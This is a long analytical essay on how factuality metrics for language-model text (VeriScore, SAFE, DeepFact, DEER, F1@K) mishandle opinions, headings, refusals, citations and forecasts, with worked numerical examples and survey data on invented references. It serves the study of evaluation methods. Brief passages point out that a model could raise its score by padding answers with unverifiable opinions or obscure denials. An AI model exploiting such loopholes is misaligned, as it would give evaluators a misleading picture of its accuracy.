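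### Leaving out claims that could be checked

A stricter labeller lets fewer opinions through but also discards some real claims. Suppose it keeps a share $r_t$ of the true claims and a share $r_f$ of the false ones. Out of every 100 checkable claims, $100p\,r_t$ true ones and $100(1-p)\,r_f$ false ones remain, so the measured precision is

$$m = \frac{p\,r_t}{p\,r_t + (1-p)\,r_f}.$$

If the labeller keeps the same share of true claims ($r_t$) as of false claims ($r_f$), precision does not change, however many claims it discards. Measured precision rises when the labeller discards a larger share of the false claims, and falls when it discards a larger share of the true ones. For example, suppose a text has 100 claims and $p$ is 0.8. With $r_t$ at 0.95 and $r_f$ at 0.70, 76 true claims and 14 false ones remain, and measured precision rises to 0.84. If we swap the two rates, it falls to 0.75.

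Labellers plausibly wrongly discard more false claims than true ones as non-verifiable. A model that lacks a detail may write something vague, which looks uncheckable. A web search also finds no evidence of an invented person or study, so a labeller that searches before deciding may judge claims about them uncheckable. Dropping common knowledge creates the opposite bias, because most of it is true.

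Little direct evidence exists on the two retention rates. Song and colleagues give an example in which SAFE's relevance check discarded a claim from an answer about beautifully decorated castles. The claim, that Castello Maniace was built between 1232 and 1239, was relevant and easy to check. They also reviewed the claims SAFE had removed and counted how many were relevant but not how many were true, so the effect on precision is unknown.

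The two kinds of labelling mistake can also cancel out. Suppose the text in the last example contains 20 non-verifiable items as well as the 100 claims. The labeller lets ten of them through, and the verifier marks two of those as supported. The score is now based on 100 items, 78 of them marked as supported, so it is 0.78 when the true precision is 0.80. Anyone who compared only the final scores would conclude that the labeller worked well, although it had dropped almost a third of the false claims and let through half of the items it should have removed.

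The verifier's mistakes also affect the score, and their effect may be larger than that of non-verifiable sentences. On claims where the two annotators in the study by Amatya and colleagues agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of those it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. So the precision it reports is probably too low even for text with only checkable claims.

### Effects on F1@K

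A non-verifiable item that the extractor fails to filter out can affect F1@K in three ways. It adds to the number of claims counted and, if it is judged supported, to the number of supported claims. VeriScore sets $K$ to a median claim count, so such items also raise $K$ if enough responses contain them.

As long as a response has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{|C| + K},$$

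where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $|C|$ the number counted. Suppose every response to a task has 20 checkable claims, 16 of them supported, so that $K$ is 20 and F1@K is 0.80. Now let five non-verifiable items into each response, with one of the five passing:

| | $S$ | $\lvert C\rvert$ | $K$ | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims only | 16 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
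| Five extra items, $K$ held at 20 | 17 | 25 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Five extra items, $K$ recalculated | 17 | 25 | 25 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

With $K$ fixed, the item that passes raises recall, which offsets part of the loss in precision. Recalculating $K$ removes that benefit, so the score falls by 12 points instead of 4. The recalculation also affects responses that contain no such items. For example, a response with 20 checkable claims, 16 of them supported, drops from 0.80 to 0.71 if opinions in other models' responses raise $K$ to 25.

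F1@K also changes the break-even pass rate. Extra items lower precision whenever $q$ is below $p$. But if $K$ is fixed and the response has fewer than $K$ supported claims, they raise F1@K whenever $q$ is above half the current F1@K. In the example, adding five items, two of which passed, would leave F1@K at 0.80 but lower precision from 0.80 to 0.72. If half the added items passed, a model could raise its F1@K by adding opinions that lower its precision. Once a response has $K$ supported claims, further items can affect F1@K only through precision.

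The effect on F1@K depends on how $K$ is defined. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes $K$ as a median of extracted claims, as VeriScore does, but *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Under that definition, non-verifiable items that fail verification do not change $K$. In the example, $K$ would rise only from 16 to 17 and recall would stay at 1, so only the drop in precision would lower F1@K, from 0.89 to 0.81. Amatya and colleagues fixed $K$ at the medians of an earlier set of responses, 20 for biographies and 19 for general questions, which prevents one model's style from changing another's score.

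### Merging "inconclusive" with "contradicted"

A verifier that compares an opinion with search results will often find nothing that supports or contradicts it, so the natural verdict is "inconclusive". VeriScore's three-verdict prompt also prescribes this verdict when a name or phrase has no clear referent, such as "Emily" or "a book", and in the human study all three annotators gave it to "Martha had passed away." This does little harm if the metric reports inconclusive claims separately. But most metrics merge them with contradicted claims, so a remark that nobody could check counts the same as a false statement.

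Most claims in the merged category are inconclusive. In VeriScore's human study, only about one in sixteen "unsupported" claims had evidence against it. The pattern also appears in *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), in which GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and an automated check compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and selected websites.

| Claims checked | Supported | Contradicted | Inconclusive | Precision if inconclusive claims are left out |
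|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore human study | 55% | 2.8% | 42.2% | 95% |
| JSFactCheckBench, evaluable claims | 53.5% | 14.4% | 32.2% | 79% |
| LLMPEDIA, random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 98% |

If the inconclusive claims count as unsupported, precision equals the figure in the "Supported" column. This choice changes the score by 25 to 40 points, compared with nine points for the choice about unevaluable claims in JSFactCheckBench.

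LLMPEDIA also shows how merging refuted and inconclusive verdicts can mislead about a trend. The project started from one article and had the model write new ones on the subjects each article linked to. One link from the start, the check supported 94 per cent of claims, refuted 2 per cent and was inconclusive on 4 per cent. Six links away, those shares were 56, 1 and 43 per cent. If inconclusive claims were counted as errors, the error rate would appear to rise from 6 to 44 per cent. Over the same distance, the share of subjects that Wikipedia covers fell from 100 to 51 per cent, so there were also fewer sources to check claims against.

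Saeed and Razniewski's figures do not quite establish their conclusion that the model's main failing is "silence, not error". Few web pages refute an invented detail about an obscure subject, so we would expect a low rate of contradiction whether the inconclusive claims were true or made up. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge elsewhere that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention. Some of the claims can be checked, however. For an article on a computational linguistics conference, Wikipedia left six of ten claims unsettled, and the wider set of websites supported five of those six.

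Dropping every inconclusive claim therefore does not solve the problem of merging. Suppose a model makes 80 true claims and 20 false ones, so its true precision is 80 per cent, and the verifier finds decisive evidence on 90 per cent of the true claims but only 20 per cent of the false ones. Counting the inconclusive claims as unsupported gives a precision of 72 per cent. Leaving them out gives 95 per cent, from 72 supported claims and 4 contradicted ones. FactBench's half weight for undecidable units does not separate opinions from inventions either. A labeller that removes uncheckable items before verification avoids part of the problem, because better evidence might settle the inconclusive claims that remain.

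### One verdict for a mixed sentence

DeepFact lets one unresolved claim decide the verdict on a whole sentence, which is strict even for purely factual text. If each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of being supported, a sentence with three claims has a 73 per cent chance of being fully supported, and one with five has a 59 per cent chance.

An attached opinion should have no effect under this rule, but it can lower the score if the verifier treats it as a claim. Take the sentence "The city bought 40 electric buses in 2023, at a cost of 30 million euros, which is impressive." A metric that counts claims would find two supported and one inconclusive, for a precision of 0.67. The strict rule would fail the whole sentence and give no credit for either fact.

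This error can only go downwards. Suppose a share $p_s$ of sentences would count as supported on their factual content, a share $\mu$ of those also contain one uncheckable part that reaches the verifier, and such parts pass at the rate $q$. The measured share is

$$m_s = p_s\,\bigl[1 - \mu\,(1-q)\bigr].$$

With $p_s$ at 0.8, $\mu$ at 0.25 and $q$ at 0.2, the score falls to 0.64. Even if every uncheckable part passed, the score would only return to 0.8, because a sentence with a false claim fails even when the opinion in it passes. But when a metric counts claims separately, an opinion that passes raises the score.

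The strict rule also affects comparisons between verifiers. To test VeriScore and similar tools on DeepFact, Huang and colleagues had each tool judge separate claims, then combined the verdicts into one per sentence. VeriScore recognised 37 per cent of supported sentences, but it may have done better on single claims. If each sentence contained three claims and the mistakes were independent, a tool that recognised 72 per cent of supported claims would recognise 37 per cent of supported sentences. Combining the verdicts this way may therefore explain part of the gap between these tools and Huang and colleagues' own verifier, which judges whole sentences.

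### Why scores differ between genres

The amount of checkable material varies enormously with the kind of text. Song and colleagues applied their extractor to model responses to 200 prompts for each of eight tasks and divided the number of claims by the number of sentences. The table sets those ratios beside the $K$ for each task and GPT-4o's precision in the later benchmark:

| Task | Claims per sentence | $K$ | GPT-4o precision |
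|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.03 | 1 | 5.3% |
| Ordinary chatbot conversations | 0.92 | 11 | 49.3% |
| Short factual questions | 1.00 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Explanations for laypeople | 1.71 | 21 | 67.1% |
| History questions | 1.90 | 21 | 54.2% |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 26 | 53.5% |
| LongFact questions | 2.24 | 32 | 85.4% |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 | 24 | 68.8% |

Stories consist largely of invented events, which the extractor is supposed to ignore. Conversations include advice, instructions and small talk. The non-fiction prompt asked for an objective and factual continuation, so almost every sentence contains names, dates or findings.

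The same labeller can therefore distort scores by very different amounts in different genres. If it lets through one non-verifiable item per hundred sentences, $\lambda$ would be 0.4 per cent in a non-fiction continuation, where those sentences would contain about 231 claims, 1.1 per cent in a conversation, with 92 claims, and 25 per cent in a story, with 3. Real leak rates surely vary by genre as well, but the last figure is in line with the 17 and 29 per cent that Song and colleagues found in stories. With $K$ at 1, a single item can also decide a story's entire score, because F1@K is 1 if the extractor finds only that item and the verifier passes it.

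GPT-4o's score of 5.3 per cent on stories is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy, especially as a story with no claims scores zero. Comparisons between tasks with more claims per sentence are safer, but several factors still affect the scores. Biographies and LongFact answers have similar ratios of claims to sentences, yet GPT-4o's precision differs by 32 points between them, so most of that gap must come from the difficulty of the subject or of finding evidence.

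On ordinary conversations, the second version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 54.8 on F1@K, ahead of GPT-4o's 51.5. GPT-4o led it by 13 to 27 points on the other five main tasks. Non-verifiable items could explain the reversal, since conversations had the lowest ratio of the six tasks. The low $K$, which limits the reward for GPT-4o's longer answers, or responses with no claims could also explain it. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

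## Headings, transitions, citations and reference lists

The share of non-verifiable items in a score depends partly on how software splits a text into sentences. Most splitters rely on full stops and similar marks, but headings, table captions and list items often have none, or have them in odd places. A splitter can join a heading to the sentence below it. It can also break the caption "Table 1. Typical maintenance costs" into "Table 1." and "Typical maintenance costs", neither of which is a claim.

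### Fragments

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested Claimify, their system for extracting claims with a language model, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Many answers contained bulleted lists whose items had no closing punctuation, so a standard splitter would have treated a whole list as one sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore split each answer at its line breaks first, then into sentences, and joined any piece shorter than five characters to the next one. About 8 per cent of the resulting 6,490 "sentences" were not proper statements. These included sentences that lacked key information or were not declarative, preambles ("Here are some examples") and entries from reference lists.

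They then counted malformed claims of the same kinds in the output of four extractors, including DnD, which splits a sentence into claims and adds missing context in one step:

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Malformed claims |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 24,185 | 2.25% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 0.77% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 0.55% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 0.03% |

SAFE and DnD do worst, probably because their prompts give no instructions for sentences without facts. A verifier can do little with a malformed claim like "Yashoda suggested the playfully", but the fault is obvious. Song and colleagues found the claim "3.2 is a number" in SAFE's output, which may have come from a section number or a stray figure. It is grammatical and true, so any verifier would pass it.

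The percentages in the table understate the problem, because an extractor can also turn a fragment into a well-formed claim. Before one of their tests, Metropolitansky and Larson removed 2,900 of the 73,229 claims because the claim or its source line was malformed. Going by the table, about 840 of these claims were malformed, so the other 2,060 or so were well-formed claims that the extractors had made from headings, preambles and other malformed lines.

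Some of these repairs are legitimate. The list item "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018" has no main verb, but a reader can still learn the date of the announcement from it. Claimify discarded the item because it was unclear whether Taniguchi had made the announcement or created the winning project. The date was checkable on either reading, so the metric left out a verifiable fact.

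Many fragments can be understood in context. Claimify can give the language model the headings above a sentence, and Niwa and colleagues told their annotators to restore missing subjects from the question and the answer before judging a claim unreadable. Of the 1,952 claims they annotated for JSFactCheckBench, they dropped only 20 as unreadable, but that label required all three annotators to agree.

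### Sentences that introduce or sum up

Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators that a sentence introducing what follows or summarizing what came before usually contains no verifiable claim. Their example is "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:", followed by a list. The list items state the facts, so counting the opening line too would score the same content twice. Such lines are also often too general to check. Claimify rejected a sentence about the many archaeological discoveries that had changed our view of human history because the sentence named none of them.

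The rule works badly for a recap that overstates what it sums up. Suppose a report on a city's buses gives figures for two of five depots, where maintenance costs fell by 12 per cent, and then concludes, "In short, electric buses have cut maintenance costs across the city." A labeller who follows the rule closely will remove this sentence because it is a high-level conclusion to the preceding sentences. But it makes a checkable claim that the figures do not support, and it may be the only sentence a hurried reader sees. With that sentence removed, the report could score 100 per cent even if its main message was false.

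This kind of error can easily occur in recaps. Huang and colleagues' list of errors in deep research reports includes generalising beyond the evidence, turning limited findings into absolutes and dropping conditions. In one of their examples, a passage sums up three methods for scheduling construction projects and calls reinforcement learning the most promising for changing conditions. An expert marked the claim inconclusive because recent surveys had not found reinforcement learning better than the alternatives overall. A labeller that removed every summary sentence would have missed this claim.

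A better test is whether the neighbouring sentences entail the recap. If they do, the metric can drop the recap as a duplicate. Otherwise, the recap adds information that needs its own check. This test requires only the text, not a search.

In DEER, Han and colleagues exclude structural summaries, but they also warn the classifying model that a paper's conclusions and findings are specific claims that need evidence. Under these instructions, the sentence about the depots could be excluded or treated as a claim. "This section compares costs" is easier to classify, because its truth depends only on the document and no public source can confirm or refute it.

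### Facts inside headings and questions

The heading "Fleet costs" names a topic. "Why costs fell after 2023" also takes for granted that costs fell after 2023, which linguists call a presupposition. A presupposition remains in questions and denials, so "Did the fall in costs surprise the council?" and "The fall in costs did not surprise the council" both imply that costs fell. Some headings state a claim outright, such as "Maintenance costs fell by 12 per cent".

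DeepFact classifies section titles and questions as non-verifiable because of their function in the document, so a labeller could miss what they imply. One DeepFact report, on HIV prevention drugs, has paragraphs labelled "Cost and Insurance Coverage" and "Regulatory Delays". Only the second label implies that something happened. Ignoring that implication does little harm here, because the paragraph below the label describes the pending approvals. The risk is greater when the body never states what the heading implies, which might happen if a model writes its headings before it finds the evidence.

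Questions vary in the same way. "Will other cities follow?" presupposes nothing a fact-checker would dispute, but "Why did maintenance costs fall by 12 per cent?" repeats the false figure from sentence 5 of the bus passage.

A presupposition can also come from the user. Niwa and colleagues classed five of the 85 questions in JSFactCheckBench as leading, meaning that the question assumes something and invites agreement, and nine more as reporting something the asker had heard. Their extraction step adds context to each claim, including presuppositions, so that the claim makes sense alone. This usually helps, but suppose a user wrongly believes that costs fell and asks why, and the model replies, "The city opened a new depot in 2023." An extractor might write, "The city's new depot, which lowered costs, opened in 2023," and the model would lose credit for the user's mistake. Claimify puts inferred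 words in square brackets, so a checker can at least see what the model did not write.

The simplest way to handle headings and questions is to state what each one presupposes as a separate claim ("Costs fell after 2023") and discard that claim if it already appears in the body.

### Refusals and statements of absence

Three sentences can all result from a failed search:

- "I cannot answer questions about the bus fleet."
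- "The search found no audit of the bus fleet."
- "The city has not published an audit of the bus fleet."

Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators to treat apologies and statements that a search found nothing as containing no verifiable claims, since both concern the model's inability to answer. JSFactCheckBench similarly treats a model's remarks about its own abilities as unevaluable.

Niwa and colleagues use the term "negative existential" for a claim that something does not exist or has not happened. One example is a claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. If none of the web pages collected for such a claim mentions the denied event, their annotators mark the claim as supported, record no evidence link, and comment that they could not find the event.

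The second and third sentences are false under different conditions. "The search found no audit" is false only if the search returned an audit. It remains true if the search missed one, and outsiders usually cannot see the search log. "The city has not published an audit" is false if a published audit exists anywhere, even if the model searched thoroughly. A model with empty search results can write either sentence, and the wording determines whether the item enters the score.

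Deep research reports also contain sentences that are neither clearly verifiable nor clearly non-verifiable. The report on HIV drugs states that similar data for a second drug "is absent in the sources". To check that, a reader would have to read every source in the reference list.

Finding nothing is good evidence of absence only when the search would probably have found the thing. Suppose it is equally likely that the city has or has not published an audit, and let $d$ be the probability that the search finds an audit if there is one. After an empty search, the probability that no audit exists is

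$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,(1-d)} = \frac{1}{2-d}.$$

This is 91 per cent when $d$ is 0.9, but only 59 per cent when $d$ is 0.3. News sites would surely report an official warning of extreme heat, so the weather agency example is strong, but they might not report a minor municipal audit. The JSFactCheckBench annotators saw at most ten pages per claim, and the search excluded PDF files.

Positive evidence is better when it exists. For example, when checking the claim that nobody had announced the abolition of a Japanese gift-tax exemption, annotators found a page stating that the existing system would stay in place.

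The rule for negative existentials also treats opposite claims unequally. When a search finds nothing, "The city has published an audit" is labeled not enough information, while "The city has not published an audit" is labeled supported. A model could therefore raise its score by adding obscure denials. DeepFact requires sources to cover every factual element of a supported sentence, so, read literally, its rule would make the same denial inconclusive.

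### Four checks on a citation

Citations raise a different problem, because a citation can be wrong when the sentence around it is right. Huang and colleagues include bare citations in their list of non-verifiable types, as a matter of formatting. Yet an invented article is not a formatting error, and their own list of errors begins with citations of sources, authors or quotations that do not exist, followed by real facts credited to the wrong author, venue or year.

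The two lists are compatible if the non-verifiable type covers only the bare string and the error list covers the sentence that uses it. But an entry in a reference list isn't part of a sentence, so neither rule calls for checking it, even though a library catalogue could show whether the work exists.

It helps to separate four checks. The failures below all concern a sentence about the price of the 40 buses and a citation of a 2024 report by the Transit Office:

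| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | The Transit Office published no such report. |
| Are its details right? | The report exists, but it dates from 2022. |
| Does it support the sentence? | The report exists, but it gives no price. |
| Does the sentence report the work correctly? | The sentence says the office "argues" that the price was too high, but the office only stated the price. |

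The buses may have cost 30 million euros in every row. If so, a verifier that searches the web for the price alone would return "supported" each time.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them credits an article about avatars in virtual environments to "John Smith and Jane Doe". The journal is real, but the article, its web address and its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) are not.

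References with wrong details are hard to separate from invented ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 survey papers about AI, reports 13 fabricated references. It classes four as "likely fabricated" and nine as "chimeric", a mixture of real and false details. One entry, for a benchmark called CodeMixBench, had two added co-authors, who also appear on another listed paper for which no record exists. A search by title alone would not catch this error. The number of invented references is either four or 13, depending on whether chimeric ones count.

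*Support.* Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, measured support in 100 reports from each of four commercial deep research systems. A language model compared each claim with each source cited for it and gave 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Fan and colleagues published the average score and the share of pairs with full support, and the other two shares follow from those:

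| System | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's system had the largest share of fully supported pairs and also the largest share with no support. The choice of best system depends on how heavily one penalizes partial support. Some partial scores may be unfair because the judge looked at each source separately. If two sources each support half of a claim, the claim gets two partial scores even though the sources together support it fully. The scale also has no score for a source that does not exist.

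A cited source can support a sentence and still be wrong. One report in DeepFact stated that some research proposes training special models to score long texts, and it cited a paper that attributed this proposal to another team. DeepFact's verifier labeled the sentence "supported". The expert checked the other team's paper, found that the team had used existing language models as judges, and marked the sentence as contradicted.

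Sentences of the form "X argues Y" or "X found Y" make a claim about X as well as about Y. To test their annotators, Huang and colleagues swapped the names in a sentence that credited one finding about antibiotic resistance in soil to Guo and colleagues and another to Forsberg and colleagues. The findings themselves were unchanged, so a pipeline that removed the names before searching would not detect the swap.

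Models make this mistake unprompted. The report on HIV drugs stated that 75 per cent of American participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred injections to daily pills. The expert marked this as contradicted because the trial was not due to finish until December 2025 and the cited press release did not mention it. The first reason is weak, since trials can publish interim results, but the second shows that the citation does not support the claim. Other studies had found similar preferences, so the report may have been roughly right about patients but credited the finding to the wrong study.

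Extraction can damage attributions too. When Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model break sentences into elements, it dropped Einstein from a mention of his recognition that light travels at a constant speed, leaving only the claim about light. Another sentence began "According to CNN" and contained praise for solar power, followed by a statement that it could soon dominate the American grid. Claimify could not determine whether that statement came from CNN or the writer. The grammar allows both readings, and they require different checks.

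### Citations inherited from earlier sentences

Checking for support requires a source, but writers do not repeat a citation in every sentence. Han and colleagues deal with this in DEER by a method they call back-tracking, in which an uncited sentence inherits the citations of the earlier sentences it depends on. Number the sentences of the report in order. Let $C_i$ be the set of citations in sentence $i$, and let $D_i$ be the earlier sentences on which a language model judges its meaning to depend. The verifier then checks sentence $i$ against the combined set

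$$E_i = C_i \cup \bigcup_{j \in D_i} C_j.$$

The formula allows a sentence to depend on several others, but in the implementation the model identifies only one earlier sentence, which must contain a citation.

The worked example has four sentences. The first, "Multi-junction solar cells achieved efficiencies above 45% in laboratories", has a citation. The second attributes the increase to layering different semiconductor materials and inherits that citation. The third, "The enhanced efficiency will reduce the land area required for solar farms", is in the next paragraph and also inherits it. The last claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. It depends on none of the others, so it has no source and the verifier skips it.

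The sentence about land area shows a weakness in inheriting citations. It is a prediction, which would count as non-verifiable under DeepFact, and a laboratory study of efficiency probably doesn't cover land. Han and colleagues argue that a wrongly inherited citation does little damage, because the claim passes only if the source supports it. That keeps false claims from passing, but a correct claim can still be marked "not supported" if the model picks the wrong earlier sentence and inherits an irrelevant source.

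Han and colleagues validated the method by comparing the inherited citations with those that experts had assigned. Their baseline was to collect every citation within a window of $k$ sentences centred on the claim. The Jaccard index is the number of citations that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either.

| Method | Jaccard index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-tracking | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
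| Window, $k = 5$ | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Window, $k = 10$ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Window, $k = 15$ | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

Back-tracking is slightly more precise than the smallest window but finds fewer of the right citations. The test covered only 131 claims, so a difference of 2.5 points in the Jaccard index amounts to about three claims. The claims came from two reports, and Han and colleagues included only those that the model had correctly classified as depending on an earlier citation. In normal use, the model will also misclassify some such claims as recaps or common knowledge and never look for their sources.

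The same caution applies to the estimate that DEER can check about 91 per cent of verifiable claims. Of the claims, 62.5 per cent have their own citation, and adding 74 per cent of the rest gives 90 per cent. The estimate therefore seems to assume that the model recognises every claim that depends on an earlier citation.

A bad reference also affects the claims that inherit it. About six claims inherit a citation for every ten that have their own. If invented references were spread evenly, then for every ten claims that cited one directly, about six more would lack a usable source.

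DEER does not clearly distinguish invented sources from inaccessible ones. If a page does not open, the verifier records an error, whether the address never existed or the article is behind a paywall.

### How often models invent references

The most direct measurements concern web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers ten models on a benchmark of research tasks and three on ExpertQA. Depending on the model, between 5 and 18 per cent of the cited addresses did not open, and between 3 and 13 per cent were invented. Deep research agents had the highest rates of invention, even though searching the web is their main function. Some models had invented every address that failed. Others had cited pages that once existed but have since disappeared, which suggests that the models had retrieved them.

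When the models could check links with a tool called urlhealth and correct their own citations, the share of failing links fell below 1 per cent, though the benefit depended on how well each model used tools. A working link may still lead to a page that has nothing to do with the sentence citing it.

Invented references have also reached published papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises two large studies. In *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported 4,046 fabricated citations among 125.6 million references in biomedical papers, or about one in 31,000. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 contained at least one fabricated citation, compared with one in 277 from early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000 fabricated citations appeared across four collections of papers in 2025.

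The second figure is 36 times the first, although the two studies examined similar numbers of references. Topaz and colleagues counted the cases they found in one field, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total for several collections. This difference may explain much of the gap. The upward trend is much more certain than the level.

Studies of single fields show the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three confirmed invented references at the main American conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Nobody knows how many of the references a model wrote, so none of these counts is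 an error rate for language models.

Detection is unreliable because it can both flag genuine references and miss fabricated ones. Of the 464 suspicious references examined for *Testing Our Foundations*, cautious manual checks confirmed 30 as fabricated. In the audit of AI surveys, an earlier version of the software failed to read any citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

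Citations may also become harder to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8 per cent of non-existent citations submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. Once a paper is public, bibliographic databases can copy its references, so a later search may find a record of a work that does not exist.

A factuality score is a poor measure of whether a report's references are real. For example, a report might have 60 factual claims, 45 of them supported, and 40 reference entries, four of them invented. Leaving out the entries gives a factual precision of 0.75, whether four or all 40 are invented. If the extractor turns each entry into a claim that the work exists, and the verifier judges those claims correctly, precision rises to 0.81 even though a tenth of the references are fake. Reporting the references separately, as 36 real works out of 40, avoids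 both problems.

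## Predictions, hypotheses and speculation

A checker can use a library catalogue today to find out whether a cited report exists. A prediction that a city will replace its bus fleet by 2032 can't be verified yet, but anyone will be able to check it once that year is over. No future event would refute the speculation that "Electric buses could transform urban life." DeepFact's label "None" covers both the prediction and the speculation. Using one label is fine for a score calculated once, but the two sentences differ in when they become checkable and in what a checker could find before then.

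### Six kinds of sentence

| Kind and example | Checkable today | Checkable later | Never checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's intention: "We will extend this study to trams." | Whether the writer has published such a plan | Whether the writer did it | Whether the writer meant it |
| Dated, measurable forecast: "The city will replace its whole fleet by 2032." | Whether the city has announced this | Whether it happened | Nothing important |
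| Forecast with no date or measure: "Electric buses will become more important." | Whether experts expect it | Only a version with an agreed date and measure | The sentence as it stands |
| Conditional: "If battery prices halve, the city will buy more buses." | Any calculation behind it | The outcome, if prices do halve | The outcome, if they don't |
| Hypothesis: "We hypothesise that cold weather shortens the buses' range." | What existing studies found | What new tests find | Whether it holds in every case |
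| Possibility: "Electric buses could transform urban life." | Whether anything rules it out | Whether it happened | That it was never possible |

A forecast with a deadline can be confirmed early, but it usually can't be proved false until the deadline passes. For example, "The city will replace its whole fleet by the end of 2032" would come true in 2029 if the city retired its last diesel bus that year, but nobody could call it false before the end of 2032 unless the plan became impossible. Without the deadline, the forecast could still come true but could hardly ever be proved false.

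Some conditionals about the future can be checked without waiting for the outcome. Suppose the city had no electric buses before it bought 40 in 2023. Arithmetic is then enough to check the sentence "If the city buys 20 more each year from 2024 and retires none, it will have 200 by the end of 2031". The JSFactCheckBench guidelines class hypothetical conditionals as unevaluable, so a labeller who followed them would probably discard this sentence.

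Hypotheses are easy to misjudge for a similar reason. DeepFact gives the example "Does larger model size improve calibration?", where calibration means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Published experiments could support or contradict the corresponding statement, "Larger models are better calibrated", even if it began with "We hypothesise that".

Statements of intent raise a problem specific to model-written reports. In a research paper, the "we" in "We will extend this study to trams" refers to the researchers who plan the work. If a deep research agent copies the sentence into its report, "we" no longer refers to them. A checkable version would name the researchers and say that they plan to extend the study to trams.

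### Two readings of an announced plan

"The city will replace its whole fleet by 2032" can be a prediction or a report of a plan, because English uses "will" for both. The prediction can't be verified yet, but council minutes could already confirm that the city has announced such a plan.

Suppose the council voted for the plan in 2024 and will vote in 2028 to postpone the deadline to 2038, with some diesel buses still running in 2033:

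| Claim | Checked in 2026 | Checked in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| "The council voted in 2024 to replace the whole fleet by 2032." | True | True |
| "The city plans to replace its whole fleet by 2032." | True | False |
| "The city will replace its whole fleet by 2032." | Not yet known | False |
| "The city has replaced its whole fleet." | False | False |

The second claim can be checked at any time, but the result depends on when it is checked. Niwa and colleagues handle such claims by defining factuality relative to a specified reference point.

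A speaker in the Israeli parliament said that the Ministry of Health had announced on 30 January 2020 that the coronavirus would reach Israel sooner or later. The ministry's records could confirm the announcement immediately, but only later events could confirm the forecast. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* records who makes each claim and whether that source presents it as certain, probable or possible. An extractor needs to preserve this information to keep the announcement separate from the forecast.

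Extraction can easily lose the attribution that makes a prediction checkable. If an extractor splits "The council announced that the city will replace its whole fleet by 2032" into the smallest possible claims, it may produce "The council made an announcement" and "The city will replace its whole fleet by 2032". The first is trivial and the second is a prediction, so a checker can no longer confirm that the council announced the replacement. An extractor can also make a prediction checkable by adding context so that the sentence is self-contained, as in "Under its 2024 transport plan, the city will replace its whole fleet by 2032", which a checker can compare with the plan.

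In Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson have the model rewrite partly verifiable sentences to keep only the verifiable part. "The city, which bought 40 electric buses in 2023, will replace its whole fleet by 2032" should become a claim about the 40 buses. But if a sentence reports that the council announced this forecast, the same step could remove the forecast and lose what the council announced.

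*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a prompt that has the model copy claims exactly as written and forbids rephrasing or interpretation. Copying preserves phrases such as "announced that" and "may", but it also leaves sentence 7 ambiguous.

The most serious change turns a forecast into a past event. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) created such errors in *InFi-Check* to test fact-checking models, for example by changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". They classed these as "predicate errors", along with errors that swap one relation for another. When the models had to name the type of error without seeing an example, GPT-4.1 recognised 86 per cent of predicate errors and GPT-5 recognised 64 per cent. Two smaller models that Bai and colleagues trained for the task recognised 94 and 95 per cent.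 The results don't separate altered forecasts from swapped relations, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that a general-purpose verifier can't be relied on to catch this mistake if an extractor makes it.

### When a source makes the same forecast

Some extractors don't remove forecasts. Song and colleagues don't require the event in a verifiable claim to have already happened, so a claim that a fleet will be replaced by a certain date could qualify. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) is even broader. It defines a claim as "an assertion that could be true or false" and instructs the model to prefer recall to precision, so most forecasts would count as claims.

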